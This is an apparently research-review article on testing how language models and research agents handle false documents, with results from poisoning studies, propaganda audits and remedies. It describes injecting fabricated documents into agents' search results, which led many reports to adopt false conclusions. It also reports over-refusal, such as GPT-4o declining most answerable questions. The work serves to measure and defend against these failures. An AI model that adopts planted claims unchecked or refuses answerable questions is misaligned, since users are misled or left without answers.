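These odds are about whether the treatment works, which is not always what the user wants to know. Suppose a user gives the model the edited earache trial and makes one of three requests.

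A user who asks the model to "summarise these trials" wants to know what the text contains. A good answer gives the reported figures, 7 percent still in pain with the hammer and 25 percent with a placebo, and attributes them to the trial. It should add that a hammer is not a treatment for earache and that the treatment's name is probably an error. Leaving out the figures because they are implausible would fail the request.

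If the user asks "What should a patient take?", the question is about the world, and the trial is only one piece of evidence. A good answer sets the trial aside, explains why, and relies on established knowledge about pain relievers for children, such as ibuprofen and acetaminophen. If the model can't give advice safely, it should at least not recommend the hammer.

When a user asks a model to check the trials for errors, a good answer identifies the hammer as an error, points out that no placebo could match it, and suggests comparing the text with the original publication. It may propose ibuprofen as the missing name, but only as a guess.

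The table shows how four fixed responses would fare under each request.

| Response | "Summarise" | "What should a patient take?" | "Check for errors" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The hammer relieved pain better than a placebo." | Accurate, but lacks a warning | Dangerous | Misses the error |
| "Ibuprofen relieved pain better than a placebo." | Misreports the text | Useful, but hides the problem | Hides the error |
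| "The trial reports less pain with a hammer, which is probably the wrong name." | Good | Safe, but gives no advice | Good |
| "Uncertain." | Not a summary | Safe, but unhelpful | Does not identify the error |

MedCounterFact's plain evidence prompt is closest to the first request, and Mo and colleagues' worry about patients concerns the second. Much of the disagreement disappears once researchers specify which request their test makes. The third response works well for two of the requests and does no harm for the other, but several of these tests cannot credit it. For example, Ponkshe and colleagues compare the probabilities of two values, and one of Kochelka and colleagues' prompts prohibits disclaimers.

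*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) varied the request while keeping the underlying conflict the same. For example, a passage might attribute the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to the planet's gravity (plausible but contrary to what the model believed) or to a dance party (implausible). When told to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 got 89.2 percent right with a passage that agreed with it, 33.7 percent with a plausible contradiction and 71.8 percent with an implausible one. It could evidently discount absurd evidence far better than plausible evidence, whereas the models tested in MedCounterFact hardly distinguished between the two.

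When GPT-5.2 was asked to answer only from the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with ones that matched its beliefs, although it was instructed to set those beliefs aside. It therefore gave absurd passages too little weight under this request and too much under the other, so a test that used only one of the requests would have missed one of these errors.

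## Checking whether results carry over to chatbots and research agents

In most negated-source tests, the tester chooses the documents, but a chatbot or research agent with web access writes its own search terms and decides which pages to open. It also sees where each page comes from and can search again if something looks wrong. It runs whatever model its developer currently offers, which is often newer than any in the published tests.

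If a system adopts a false claim only after reading it in a document, then

adoption rate = (share of questions where it reads a false document) × (share of those where it adopts the claim)

A fixed-document test sets the first share to 1 and measures the second. Suppose a model adopts the foil on 40 percent of questions in such a test, but a live search finds a false page for only 10 percent of questions. The expected rate is then

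0.10 × 0.40 = 4 percent

This assumes the second share stays at 40 percent, which it may not. An agent that can look for other evidence might reject more false claims, while one that compiles a long report from dozens of pages might check each claim less carefully.

### RAGuard: misleading posts that nobody edited

*Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses documents that people wrote for their own reasons. Its benchmark, RAGuard, starts with 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates from 2000 to 2024. The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated each claim, and the researchers kept those they could class as true or false, in roughly equal numbers.

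They then used Google to find 16,331 Reddit posts related to the claims and had GPT-4 judge each claim from one post at a time. They labelled a post "supporting" if GPT-4 reached the right verdict (2,685 posts), "misleading" if it reached the wrong one (1,812) and "unrelated" if it found the post irrelevant (11,834).

Eight models classified the claims as true or false under several conditions, with a warning that the posts might be irrelevant or wrong. The table shows their accuracy in percent.

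| Model | No posts | One post from a search | Five posts from a search | Misleading posts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5 | 70.1 | 68.6 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0 | 66.9 | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.3 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 46.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0 | 59.1 | 58.9 | 26.9 |
| o4-mini | 63.7 | 62.8 | 63.1 | 33.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5 | 59.4 | 61.4 | 36.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.1 | 56.7 | 57.6 | 30.6 |
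| OLMo 1B | 56.9 | 52.7 | 49.7 | 44.0 |

Every model did best without any posts. A search that returned one post cost them between 1 and 5 points. With only misleading posts, they lost between 13 and 39 points. (The average drop of 46.5 percent that Zeng and colleagues report is a relative figure, and it matches their table only without OLMo.)

The way the researchers selected the misleading posts probably inflates the second loss. GPT-4 would have misjudged some of these claims whatever it read, so hard claims are likely to be over-represented. Only 788 claims have a misleading post, while the "no posts" column covers all 2,648. A fair comparison needs closed-book accuracy on the same 788 claims.

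The search conditions avoid this problem because they use the full set of claims. A search for one post returned a misleading one for 21.3 percent of claims. With an average loss of 28.5 points from misleading posts, the product rule predicts a loss of

0.213 × 28.5 ≈ 6 points

The actual average was 3.4. The supporting posts that the search returned probably account for some of the difference, and 28.5 is probably too high. Either way, the figure from the fixed documents was a poor estimate of the harm from an actual search.

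Four people also judged 64 of the claims. The posts helped the two who knew only the basics of politics and made little difference to the two with doctoral-level training in related fields. The models, by contrast, did worse with posts. Four people are too few to represent human readers. The comparison also favours people, because the misleading posts were labelled that way for having fooled GPT-4. Posts that had fooled people might well produce the opposite result.

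### True statements about the wrong year

Some of RAGuard's posts mislead without contradicting the claim. In one example, the claim concerns 2010 and the post describes the start of the COVID pandemic. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, compared such documents with false ones. They wrote 959 multiple-choice questions, each about a particular time, place or entity, such as California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015. For that question, a true statement about 2016 and a false one about 2015 could support the same wrong answer.

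Six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters each answered the questions they had already got right without any added context. They switched to the wrong answer on 29.3 percent of these questions after reading the true statement and on 75.4 percent after reading the false one. OLMo 2 13B accounts for much of the 29.3 percent, since it switched on 72.8 percent after the true statement, while the other five models averaged about 21 percent. Adding a correct statement about the right year cut the rates to 0.9 percent with the true statement and 21.0 percent with the false one.

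A search engine probably returns a page about the wrong year more often than one with a reversed fact, so a negated-source test may overstate the harm from a typical bad result. But Wang and colleagues used single sentences that name the year, while real pages often leave the reader to work out the date. Models may make more mistakes with such pages.

### Agents that write research reports

A deep-research agent takes a broad question, searches many times and writes a long report. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested whether false documents could change a report's conclusion. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion and had a language model write documents supporting it. They added these documents to the agents' search results without publishing anything on the web.

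The tests covered two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three models each. A report counted as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed that conclusion as its own. The model that judged adoption agreed with human readers on 99.7 percent of 300 reports.

No report reached the false conclusion when the agents had no false documents. With one false document available, an average of 54.7 percent of reports reached it. The rate rose to 61.0 percent with three false documents and did not rise further with four or five.

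A separate experiment varied when the documents arrived. The average rate was 40.5 percent when they arrived with the first search, 44.2 percent when they arrived during the research, and 85.5 percent when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report. These figures are not directly comparable with the 54.7 percent because this experiment allowed up to three documents.

An agent with research still to do may find evidence against a false claim. It may also lose the claim, since WebThinker compresses what it reads before writing. The lower early rates therefore don't show that the agents judged and rejected the claim.

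The zero without false documents is less informative than it looks. One false conclusion is that a real chemistry program has a feature it actually lacks, with invented accuracy figures. An agent would be unlikely to invent that feature on its own, whatever it knew. The models also had no closed-book answer to abandon, so the misleading rate does not apply. The study mainly tests whether an agent checks an unfamiliar claim before relying on it.

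### Separating exposure from adoption

Zhu and colleagues also recorded whether each agent had retrieved a false document, so their data provide both factors in the product rule. These results come from runs with up to three documents.

| Agent and model | Retrieved a false document | Adopted the claim after retrieving one | Adopted the claim overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeerFlow, Intern-S1-Pro | 94% | 80.9% | 76% |
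| DeerFlow, Qwen3.5-397B | 97% | 61.9% | 60% |
| DeerFlow, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 96% | 67.7% | 65% |
| WebThinker, Intern-S1-Pro | 72% | 76.4% | 55% |
| WebThinker, Qwen3.5-397B | 98% | 51.0% | 50% |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 92% | 65.2% | 60% |

With Intern-S1-Pro, WebThinker adopted the false conclusion 21 percentage points less often than DeerFlow. About 17 of those points came from WebThinker retrieving the false documents less often. When it did retrieve one, it was nearly as likely as DeerFlow to adopt the claim. Without the middle columns, a reader might credit WebThinker with much better judgement.

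The retrieval rates are also far higher than they would be for most false pages, because the researchers had a document written for each task. The overall rates therefore don't estimate how often such agents mislead their users. The rate after retrieval is more likely to carry over, though it still depends on how persuasive the documents are.

When asked to check these documents, five models with web search, including the three that ran the agents, rejected every document in the final set as misleading. This is partly because the team revised or dropped any document that one of the five accepted. But few were dropped for good, since 5,933 of the planned 6,000 remained. An agent can evidently adopt a claim that its own model would reject when asked to check it.

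The team also tested a commercial product, Gemini Deep Research, with the false documents supplied as the user's own sources and web search left on. Gemini adopted the false conclusion in 27 percent of reports with one document and 54 percent with three. The apparent publisher affected Gemini much more than the open-source agents. When the documents seemed to come from a low-authority source, Gemini's rate fell to 8 percent, while the open-source agents still averaged 46.2 percent. The set-ups are not equivalent, however, because trusting a file is more reasonable when the user chose to provide it.

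### What further searching adds

The most direct way to check whether fixed-document results carry over is to test the same model on the same questions and collection of pages, both when it controls the search and when it doesn't. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*. The questions asked for product recommendations, and some web pages in the closed collection promoted brands that do not exist.

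In the fixed version, each model received the top pages from one search and had to answer. In the other, it could search repeatedly and choose which pages to open. Both models recommended the invented brands less often when they controlled the search. This was true even for questions where they saw a false page in both versions, so avoiding those pages can't be the whole explanation. On this task, the fixed-document test overstated how often the agents would pass on a false claim.

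The agents did not become much better at identifying unreliable evidence, though. They often left out the invented brand without explaining what was wrong with the pages promoting it.

Controlling the search did not make them safe either. Across ten agents, the study counted how often the final answer spoke well of an invented brand after the agent had seen a false page about it, including answers that only called the brand "worth considering". The rate ranged from 30 to 52 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, depending on how well supported the claim appeared, and from 33 to 48 percent for GPT-5.6. Turning on explicit reasoning lowered the rate by 10 points for Kimi K3 and 16 points for Qwen3.8-27B. Tests that switch reasoning off, as Wang and colleagues did for the Qwen models, may therefore overstate the problem for systems that use it.

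The agents looked for and opened independent evidence about the brand in only about 2 percent of runs, or 17 percent when the prompt warned them about manipulated pages. In 23 runs with the warning, an agent first accepted the brand and then found independent evidence, and in about 17 of those it dropped the brand. These counts suggest that checking often leads to a correction, although Bi and colleagues conclude that it rarely does. The sample is tiny, but failing to check looks like a bigger problem than failing to correct after a check.

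Follow-up searches may also find nothing useful. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a single search missed part of the evidence for 19 claims, although a Wikipedia collection contained all of it. Follow-up searches completed the evidence for at most three claims in any of the study's datasets. Repeating the single-search run changed its accuracy by two to five points, about as much as the agent's advantage over it. A tester who runs a search system only once could mistake this variation for an improvement.

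Searching can also bring in more copies of the false claim. *EchoSpec* (2026) reports that agents trained to search tend to follow repeated versions of a claim, even when they can run up to four searches of a large Wikipedia collection. The models it tested are small and fairly old.

### Chatbots and foreign propaganda

Tests of consumer chatbots usually rely on falsehoods that are already circulating. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online misinformation. The experiment used 15 false narratives from Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. Each narrative had a neutral question about whether something had happened and a leading question about why it had happened.

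In mid-July, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR scored an answer as a debunk only if it did three things:

- opened with an accurate answer or a direct challenge to the premise
- analysed the premise or its sources accurately somewhere in the text
- reached the right conclusion

An answer that did none of these counted as a complete failure, and one that did some counted as "muddled". The chatbots debunked the claims about three quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six chatbots rejected the premise.

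The muddled category is for answers that a search for the foil would misclassify. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It didn't say until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Its answer counts as muddled because it adopted the claim and also expressed doubt about it.

AI summaries at the top of search results debunked most of the claims overall, but less often than the chatbots did. Google's summaries usually debunked the claim, while Microsoft Bing's usually didn't. Bing produced a summary for fewer than 15 of the 30 questions, though, so its result rests on few answers.

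NPR also compared these tools with ordinary search links, this time counting an answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the claim at all. A search engine failed if every relevant link on the first page repeated the claim uncritically. By this standard, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines, and the AI summaries failed more often. The standard is generous to search engines because one good link was enough to pass, even if the user never opened it.

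The figures for individual chatbots are imprecise. If one of them debunks 75 percent of 30 questions and the answers are independent, the 95 percent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 30) ≈ 0.155

or 15 to 16 points either way. The true margin is probably wider, since the questions come in pairs about the same narrative. All of them were also in English. In a separate test of 11 chatbots, NewsGuard found that Mandarin speakers were more likely than English speakers to encounter false claims favourable to China.

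### Full Fact's less favourable result

The same month, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published the results of a trial that had begun in February. Just before publishing a fact check, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about the claim. In five months they recorded 39 major errors by the chatbots, such as accepting an AI-generated photograph of a broken aeroplane window as real.

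The two investigations differ in almost every respect.

| | NPR and NewsGuard | Full Fact |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 15 narratives spread by foreign states or their allies | Claims its reporters were already checking |
| Questions | 30, half neutral and half leading | Neutral, total not given |
| Systems | Six consumer chatbots with web access | ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three Gemini models, through developer access |
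| Timing | Up to about seven months after the claim appeared | Just before the fact check came out, then again afterwards |
| What counts as failure | Anything short of a full debunk | A "major error", which Full Fact does not define |
| Result | About three quarters debunked | 39 major errors, with no overall rate |

Full Fact's published lists have 33 entries from before the fact checks appeared and six from afterwards. One entry can cover several models, so the total is not a count of wrong answers. It also can't be turned into a failure rate, because Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked.

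Most of the errors also differ in kind from those in a negated-source test. Of the 33 earlier entries, 27 concern an image or video, and in many the model could not identify where a picture came from. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro insisted that real footage of a market fire was AI-generated. A count of adopted falsehoods would miss this error because the model rejected real evidence.

OpenAI objected that developer access does not reproduce the normal ChatGPT experience and that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images. Google objected to the use of outdated Gemini models and reported that its consumer website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. But Full Fact's articles were online by then, so the retest was easier than the original test.

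Timing may explain much of the disagreement between the two investigations. A chatbot that answers months after a rumour appeared can often find a fact check and repeat it. Full Fact asked its first questions before it had published its article. When it asked again after publication, several models gave corrected answers and some cited the article, although others repeated their mistakes.

NewsGuard's regular audits are consistent with this explanation. Its *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports that the failure rate, which includes declining to answer, fell from 40 percent in June 2025 to 25 percent in July. NewsGuard suggests that the drop may be due to less breaking news in July. The *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate above 28 percent in January 2026 for 11 chatbots and 10 new claims. Because each audit uses so few claims, a change between months may reflect differences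 in the news more than changes in the chatbots.

Web access can also make chatbots' answers better or worse. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the rate at which chatbots spread false claims doubled in a year. During that year, developers gave them web access and made them less likely to decline questions. Both changes improved some answers but led to more misinformation in others.

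A fixed test in which every document is false therefore resembles the first hours of a rumour, when nobody has yet published a correction. NPR's test is closer to a mixed set, because a search could often find the truth as well. The same model could score very differently on the two. NPR did not control what each chatbot read, so we can't tell from its results whether a model judged its sources well or found a fact check at the top of the search results.

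### Models released in autumn 2026

As of early December, there was no known negated-source test of a model released in autumn 2026. Wang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 only to prepare and screen their questions, and they write that larger commercial models and models that reason before answering remain to be tested. Zhang, Jiang and Lu tested GPT-6 Sol, but their invented scenarios had no correct answer, so the test does not show whether the model rejects false evidence.

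A system card that Anthropic published in April 2026, describing its tests of a new model, has a section on a related problem, false premises. Such tests normally put the error in the user's question, like NPR's leading questions, rather than in a document. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings. Similarly, a good score on one set of false documents does not establish that a model will reject false documents in other settings.

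Older results are a weak basis for predicting how the new models will behave. In Zhu and colleagues' study, the model with the highest score on a general index of ability had the highest adoption rate with WebThinker, and did not have the lowest with the other agent. Anyone who needs a figure for a current product has to test that product, and should record the date, the model version and every page it opens. Running the same questions closed-book and with fixed documents would show whether a low adoption rate came from what the model knew, what its search found or how it judged the pages.

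## Testing a remedy without losing useful corrections

A model can pass any negated-source test by ignoring every document, which would make retrieval pointless. Anyone testing a remedy for false documents therefore also has to check whether the model still uses true ones.

### A three-way test

The model in the earlier worked example answers 70 of 100 questions correctly closed-book. A tester runs every question once with a false document and once with a true one. The true document corrects the model on the 30 questions it got wrong and agrees with its closed-book answer on the other 70. The table gives invented results for four systems.

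| System | False documents: foil given (of 70) | True documents: wrong answers corrected (of 30) | True documents: right answers kept (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 14 | 24 | 68 |
| Ignores all documents | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Declines whenever it gets a document | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Selective remedy | 5 | 23 | 67 |

If the test uses only false documents, two useless systems tie for first place: one that always declines and one that ignores documents. Adding true documents that the model already agrees with exposes the system that always declines, but the system that ignores documents still scores perfectly. Its flaw appears only in the number of corrections (the beneficial correction rate, expressed here as a count).

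The two results for true documents should be reported separately. If a remedy cut the corrections from 24 to 18 and changed nothing else, a quarter of the useful corrections would be lost, but accuracy with true documents would fall only from 92 to 86 percent.

The example also shows how bad the documents must be before ignoring them pays. Without a remedy, the model gets 92 questions right with true documents and 50 with false ones. If a share q of the documents is false, ignoring them all is better once

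92(1 − q) + 50q < 70

which means q above about 0.52. Few search systems can be that bad, though the calculation treats a hedge and a confident falsehood as equally harmful.

*Beyond Belief* (2026) similarly calls for tests of tool-using models to measure harmful actions and completed legitimate tasks together. Its remedy, a warning given in advance, only partly protected the models.

A remedy also needs testing on false documents unlike those it was built for, because a model trained on clumsy name swaps may have learned to recognise only those.

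### Training a model to recognise edited passages

An early remedy came from Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Why So Gullible?* They started with FiD, a system that encodes each retrieved passage separately and then writes an answer from all the encodings. They added a small classifier that judges from each encoding whether someone has edited the passage, and trained both parts together by minimising the sum of three penalties:

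L = L_answer + L_classify + L_contrast

The first loss penalises wrong answers, the second penalises misjudged passages, and the third pushes the classifier to separate edited passages from original ones retrieved for the same question. The training was meant to give the encodings of edited passages a signal that would reduce those passages' influence on the answer.

The false passages were made by swapping entities. The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly, including by GPT-3.5 when its prompt identified the passages the classifier had flagged.

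| Passages edited | FiD | FiD with classifier | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 with classifier's verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 63.2 | 53.2 | 56.3 |
| 15% | 47.7 | 51.8 | 45.0 | 49.2 |
| 25% | 40.0 | 45.6 | 37.8 | 41.6 |
| 35% | 30.6 | 36.4 | 24.2 | 28.6 |

Hong and colleagues did not count corrections separately, but the first row suggests that the remedy preserved most of them. FiD answered only 14.7 percent of the questions without documents, so most of its 63 percent must have come from the passages, and the classifier barely changed that total. GPT-3.5 scored 36.8 percent without documents. With 35 percent of passages edited, it scored lower than that even after the remedy.

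When a quarter of the passages were edited, 96 percent of those the classifier flagged were edited, but it caught only 65 percent of the edited ones. When GPT-3.5 had to find the edited passages itself, only 32 percent of those it flagged were edited.

Swaps had left mismatched details in 27.5 percent of a sample, so Hong and colleagues also tested a second kind of edit, in which GPT-3.5 rewrote passages for training and GPT-4 rewrote others for testing. With 35 percent of the passages edited, the classifier raised FiD's score on the development questions by only 1.6 points, compared with 10.2 points for swaps. It detected the rewritten passages about as accurately as the swapped ones, so better detection does not guarantee better answers. A single classifier trained on both kinds of edit handled both, and the team concludes that such training is necessary.

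In the second experiment, only the false passages were machine-written, so the classifier could have learned to detect machine writing rather than false claims. Having the model that wrote the false passages also rewrite some true ones, without changing their facts, would test for this.

A more recent method trains the model on the same three cases as the three-way test. In *Parameters vs. Context*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had several models debate each training question with access to the documents. They then trained a small model to make the debate's right answers more likely and its wrong ones less likely. Each training example has a label showing whether the model's own knowledge, the document or both supported the right answer.

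On single-step questions with true documents, Qwen2.5 7B scored 31.7 percent closed-book, 74.4 percent with ordinary retrieval and 86.9 percent after the training. The trained model must therefore have answered correctly on at least

(86.9 − 31.7) / (100 − 31.7) ≈ 81 percent

of the questions that the original model got wrong. With false documents, the training raised its score from 11.3 to 37.5 percent, so the gain in resistance did not come from ignoring documents.

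But 37.5 percent is also higher than the original model's closed-book score of 32.3 percent on those questions. The gap was wider on multi-step questions where the documents gave false information about one step, at 47.6 against 25.9 percent. A model can't beat its closed-book score just by resisting false documents. The training may have taught it some of the facts or a better answer format, and the multi-step documents still contained useful true evidence. Testers should repeat the closed-book run after training to separate these effects.

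Huang and colleagues also tested irrelevant and partly relevant documents. With partly relevant ones, another training method did better than theirs on several question sets. The deliberately false documents came mainly from one benchmark, so the results provide little evidence about other kinds of edit.

### Sceptical prompts and guiding passages

Changing the prompt takes far fewer resources than training. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave six models multiple-choice questions with one right answer, one wrong answer and "I don't know". A neutral prompt asked for an answer based on the passages. A sceptical prompt added options to call the passage misleading and still choose either answer.

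A language model wrote false passages supporting the wrong answer and "guiding" passages supporting the right one. The scores below are F1 scores on questions that people had typed into Google. F1 here combines a model's accuracy on the questions it attempted with its accuracy on all the questions.

| Model | No passage | False, neutral prompt | False, sceptical prompt | True, neutral prompt | True, sceptical prompt |
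|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91.5 | 49.0 | 37.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 |
| GPT-4 | 94.4 | 35.5 | 79.0 | 98.0 | 96.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.4 | 59.8 | 86.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.8 | 37.4 | 44.0 | 96.0 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 91.3 | 51.0 | 65.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.4 | 59.4 | 87.4 | 93.8 | 96.5 |

The sceptical prompt more than doubled GPT-4's score with false passages but lowered GPT-3.5's. Even with the prompt, no model scored as high with false passages as it did with no passage.

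The sceptical prompt did little harm when the passages were true, and Su and colleagues conclude that it does not make models doubt everything. That is probably right, but the test could detect few lost corrections because GPT-4o already answered 94 percent of the questions correctly without a passage, leaving only 6 percent to correct. Some of those correct answers may also have been guesses, since the questions named only two answers. A better test would use questions that the models mostly get wrong without a passage. All the false passages came from the same prompt, so the study does not show whether scepticism helps against subtler edits.

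Guiding passages also offset false ones when the researchers mixed the two, especially when there were many false passages. But they are hard to use as a remedy because the team wrote them from the answer key. Ordinary passages from a search helped much less. When the researchers kept one false passage and added more and more real ones, scores barely rose, probably because many of the real passages did not contain the answer.

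*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a one-sentence warning can also help in debates where every agent has read a false passage. Telling the agents that the extra information might be unreliable improved accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 points when the agents voted. When the agents had read a true passage or none, the warning changed accuracy by between −6 and +3 points, and every confidence interval included zero. The study treats this as no measurable loss. A loss of 6 points would still matter to a user, so a tester should decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable and use enough questions to detect it.

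*When Context Misleads* reports that some methods for comparing a model's knowledge with its documents recover more true answers but substantially reduce accuracy when the model should follow the context.

Telling a model to answer only from its context can prevent correct answers even when every document is true. Fasolino gave a model this instruction with three true but off-topic passages, and it declined to answer in all 147 runs. The model had answered 83.7 percent of the questions correctly when given no passages and a different instruction.

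### Information about the publisher

A model may also do better if it knows who published each document. Ge, Wu and colleagues tested this with real web pages in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025). They turned fact-checked claims into yes-or-no questions, searched Google, and kept the 611 questions for which GPT-4 found pages supporting each answer. They took descriptions of the publishers from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets.

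They used the ratings in three ways: removing pages from poorly rated publishers, moving pages from better-rated publishers up the ranking, and placing a description of the publisher beside each paragraph. Removing pages hardly changed accuracy. Reranking lowered it by 2 to 4 points, perhaps because reputable pages were not always the most relevant. Adding descriptions worked best, raising accuracy from 71.4 to 73.2 percent for Llama 3.1, from 78.4 to 79.2 for Qwen2, and from 77.6 to 79.9 for Mistral.

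These gains are small, and they are even less impressive given that the right answer was "no" for 486 of the 611 questions. A program that always answered "no" would score 79.5 percent. Macro-F1, which gives "yes" and "no" equal weight, is a better measure here, and Ge and colleagues report a 10-point gain on it for Llama. But with the prompt held constant, adding publisher descriptions raised Llama's score on these questions by at most about 3 points, and some of the descriptions in that case were machine-written.

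We can't measure useful corrections from this study because it has no closed-book scores and no condition with only true pages. But its falsehoods occur naturally, so the results don't depend on a particular editing method.

The remedy depends on false claims coming from publishers with bad ratings. In a check of the dataset, the rating website had flagged only 30 percent of the misleading sources as unreliable. An edited document that keeps its original publisher's name would be a particularly hard case, because the publisher's description would make the false version seem reliable. Ge and colleagues did not test this case, but a negated-source test easily could.

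### Comparing claims before writing

Another approach is to look for disagreement among the documents before the model sees them. Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, built a system for long answers that works as follows:

1. It splits 20 retrieved passages into sentences and treats each sentence as a claim.
2. It pairs sentences from different passages that share many words, and a small model judges whether one supports or contradicts the other.
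3. It searches for evidence against the eight highest-ranked claims.
4. It scores the claims and drops those that fit badly with the rest.
5. If the remaining claims pass a final check, the language model writes from them alone. Otherwise it gets no documents and answers from its own knowledge.

The final check requires claims from at least two web domains and limits the share of contradictions among them. A claim's score is

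s = log(1 + n) + 0.5t + 0.3r

where n is the number of claims that support it, t is a trust value for the web domain and r is its search score.

To test the system, Eletter and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini make small changes to real passages, such as altering a fact, reversing a claim, slanting the framing or inventing details. The table shows average factuality scores on four sets of questions.

| Model | No documents | All true, ordinary RAG | All true, MIRAGE | Half false, ordinary RAG | Half false, MIRAGE | All false, ordinary RAG | All false, MIRAGE |
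|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.9 | 85.3 | 87.6 | 53.9 | 83.4 | 39.9 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.3 | 82.7 | 83.6 | 54.4 | 80.5 | 37.7 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.6 | 70.6 | 76.4 | 41.7 | 71.9 | 25.1 | 70.3 |

MIRAGE kept the benefit of true documents, although its final check blocked 12.8 percent of the all-true sets. Documents helped most on the biography questions, so those scores give a rough idea of how many errors the documents corrected, though they don't count individual corrections. On these questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 59.0 without documents, 84.5 with true ones, and 84.8 with true ones under MIRAGE. When half the passages were false, it scored 70.1 under MIRAGE, which preserved about 44 percent of the gain from true documents.

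When all the documents were false, the check blocked every set, and the model answered from memory. It did slightly better than in the "no documents" column, but Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that this may be due to a more cautious prompt.

The perfect block rate may come from the requirement for two domains rather than the limit on contradictions. That limit is very loose, accepting up to 98 percent contradictions, and removing it hurt performance with all-false documents far less than removing the two-domain requirement did. The editing prompt also banned web addresses from the rewritten text, and the system labels any passage without an address "unknown". If the edited passages lost their addresses, they would all have counted as one domain and failed the check whatever they claimed. Running harmless rewrites through the same process would test for this.

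Eletter and colleagues set the thresholds on a held-out fifth of the same datasets. They did not test a set of documents that all contain the same false claim, and they warn that coordinated misinformation might look trustworthy. This could happen because the scoring formula rewards agreement between sources. A false claim on two forums, each with a trust value of 0.2, gets 0.69 for the supporting copy and 0.10 for trust, for a total of 0.79 before the search score. A true claim that appears only on Wikipedia, with a trust value of 0.9, gets 0.45. MedMeta's reversed abstracts, which mostly agreed with one another, would be a harder test than passages edited one at a time.

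### When the remedy refuses too much

A remedy that makes a model more suspicious may only make it refuse more. The warnings that Mo and colleagues added to MedCounterFact hardly reduced the models' acceptance of the altered trials, but still made the models slightly more uncertain. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) measured how well more than 30 model variants judge when to refuse.

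They started with 100 questions that the leading models could answer from a supplied passage, then introduced flaws such as contradictions, missing facts and ambiguous names. They built a second set from questions with several documents. A mild flaw left the question answerable, while moderate and severe flaws required the model to refuse and give the right reason.

Claude 4 Sonnet did best with single passages, refusing for the right reason in 73.0 percent of the cases that required a refusal. With several documents, it scored 36.1 percent, and the best model, DeepSeek R1, scored 47.4 percent. A refusal for the wrong reason counts as a failure, even though it spares the user a false answer.

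GPT-4o's results show why a test needs both questions a model should refuse and questions it should answer. GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3 percent of the single-passage questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60 percent of the questions it should have answered. The questions it should have answered contained mild flaws, so its refusal rate with clean documents would probably be much lower. Across models, those that missed fewer required refusals tended to make more unnecessary ones (correlation −0.78). Giving Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 tokens to think raised its refusal accuracy by less than 1 point.

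Contradictions are the flaw most similar to a mixed set of true and negated sources. When a contradiction called for refusal, the models tested answered anyway in an average of 12 percent of cases with one passage and 44 percent with several documents. Muhamed and colleagues count all of these answers as failures, including any correct answers from a model that knew which claim was true. A negated-source test would count those correct answers as successes. A tester who combines the two tests should therefore score correct answers that report the contradiction separately from refusals and from answers that don't mention it.
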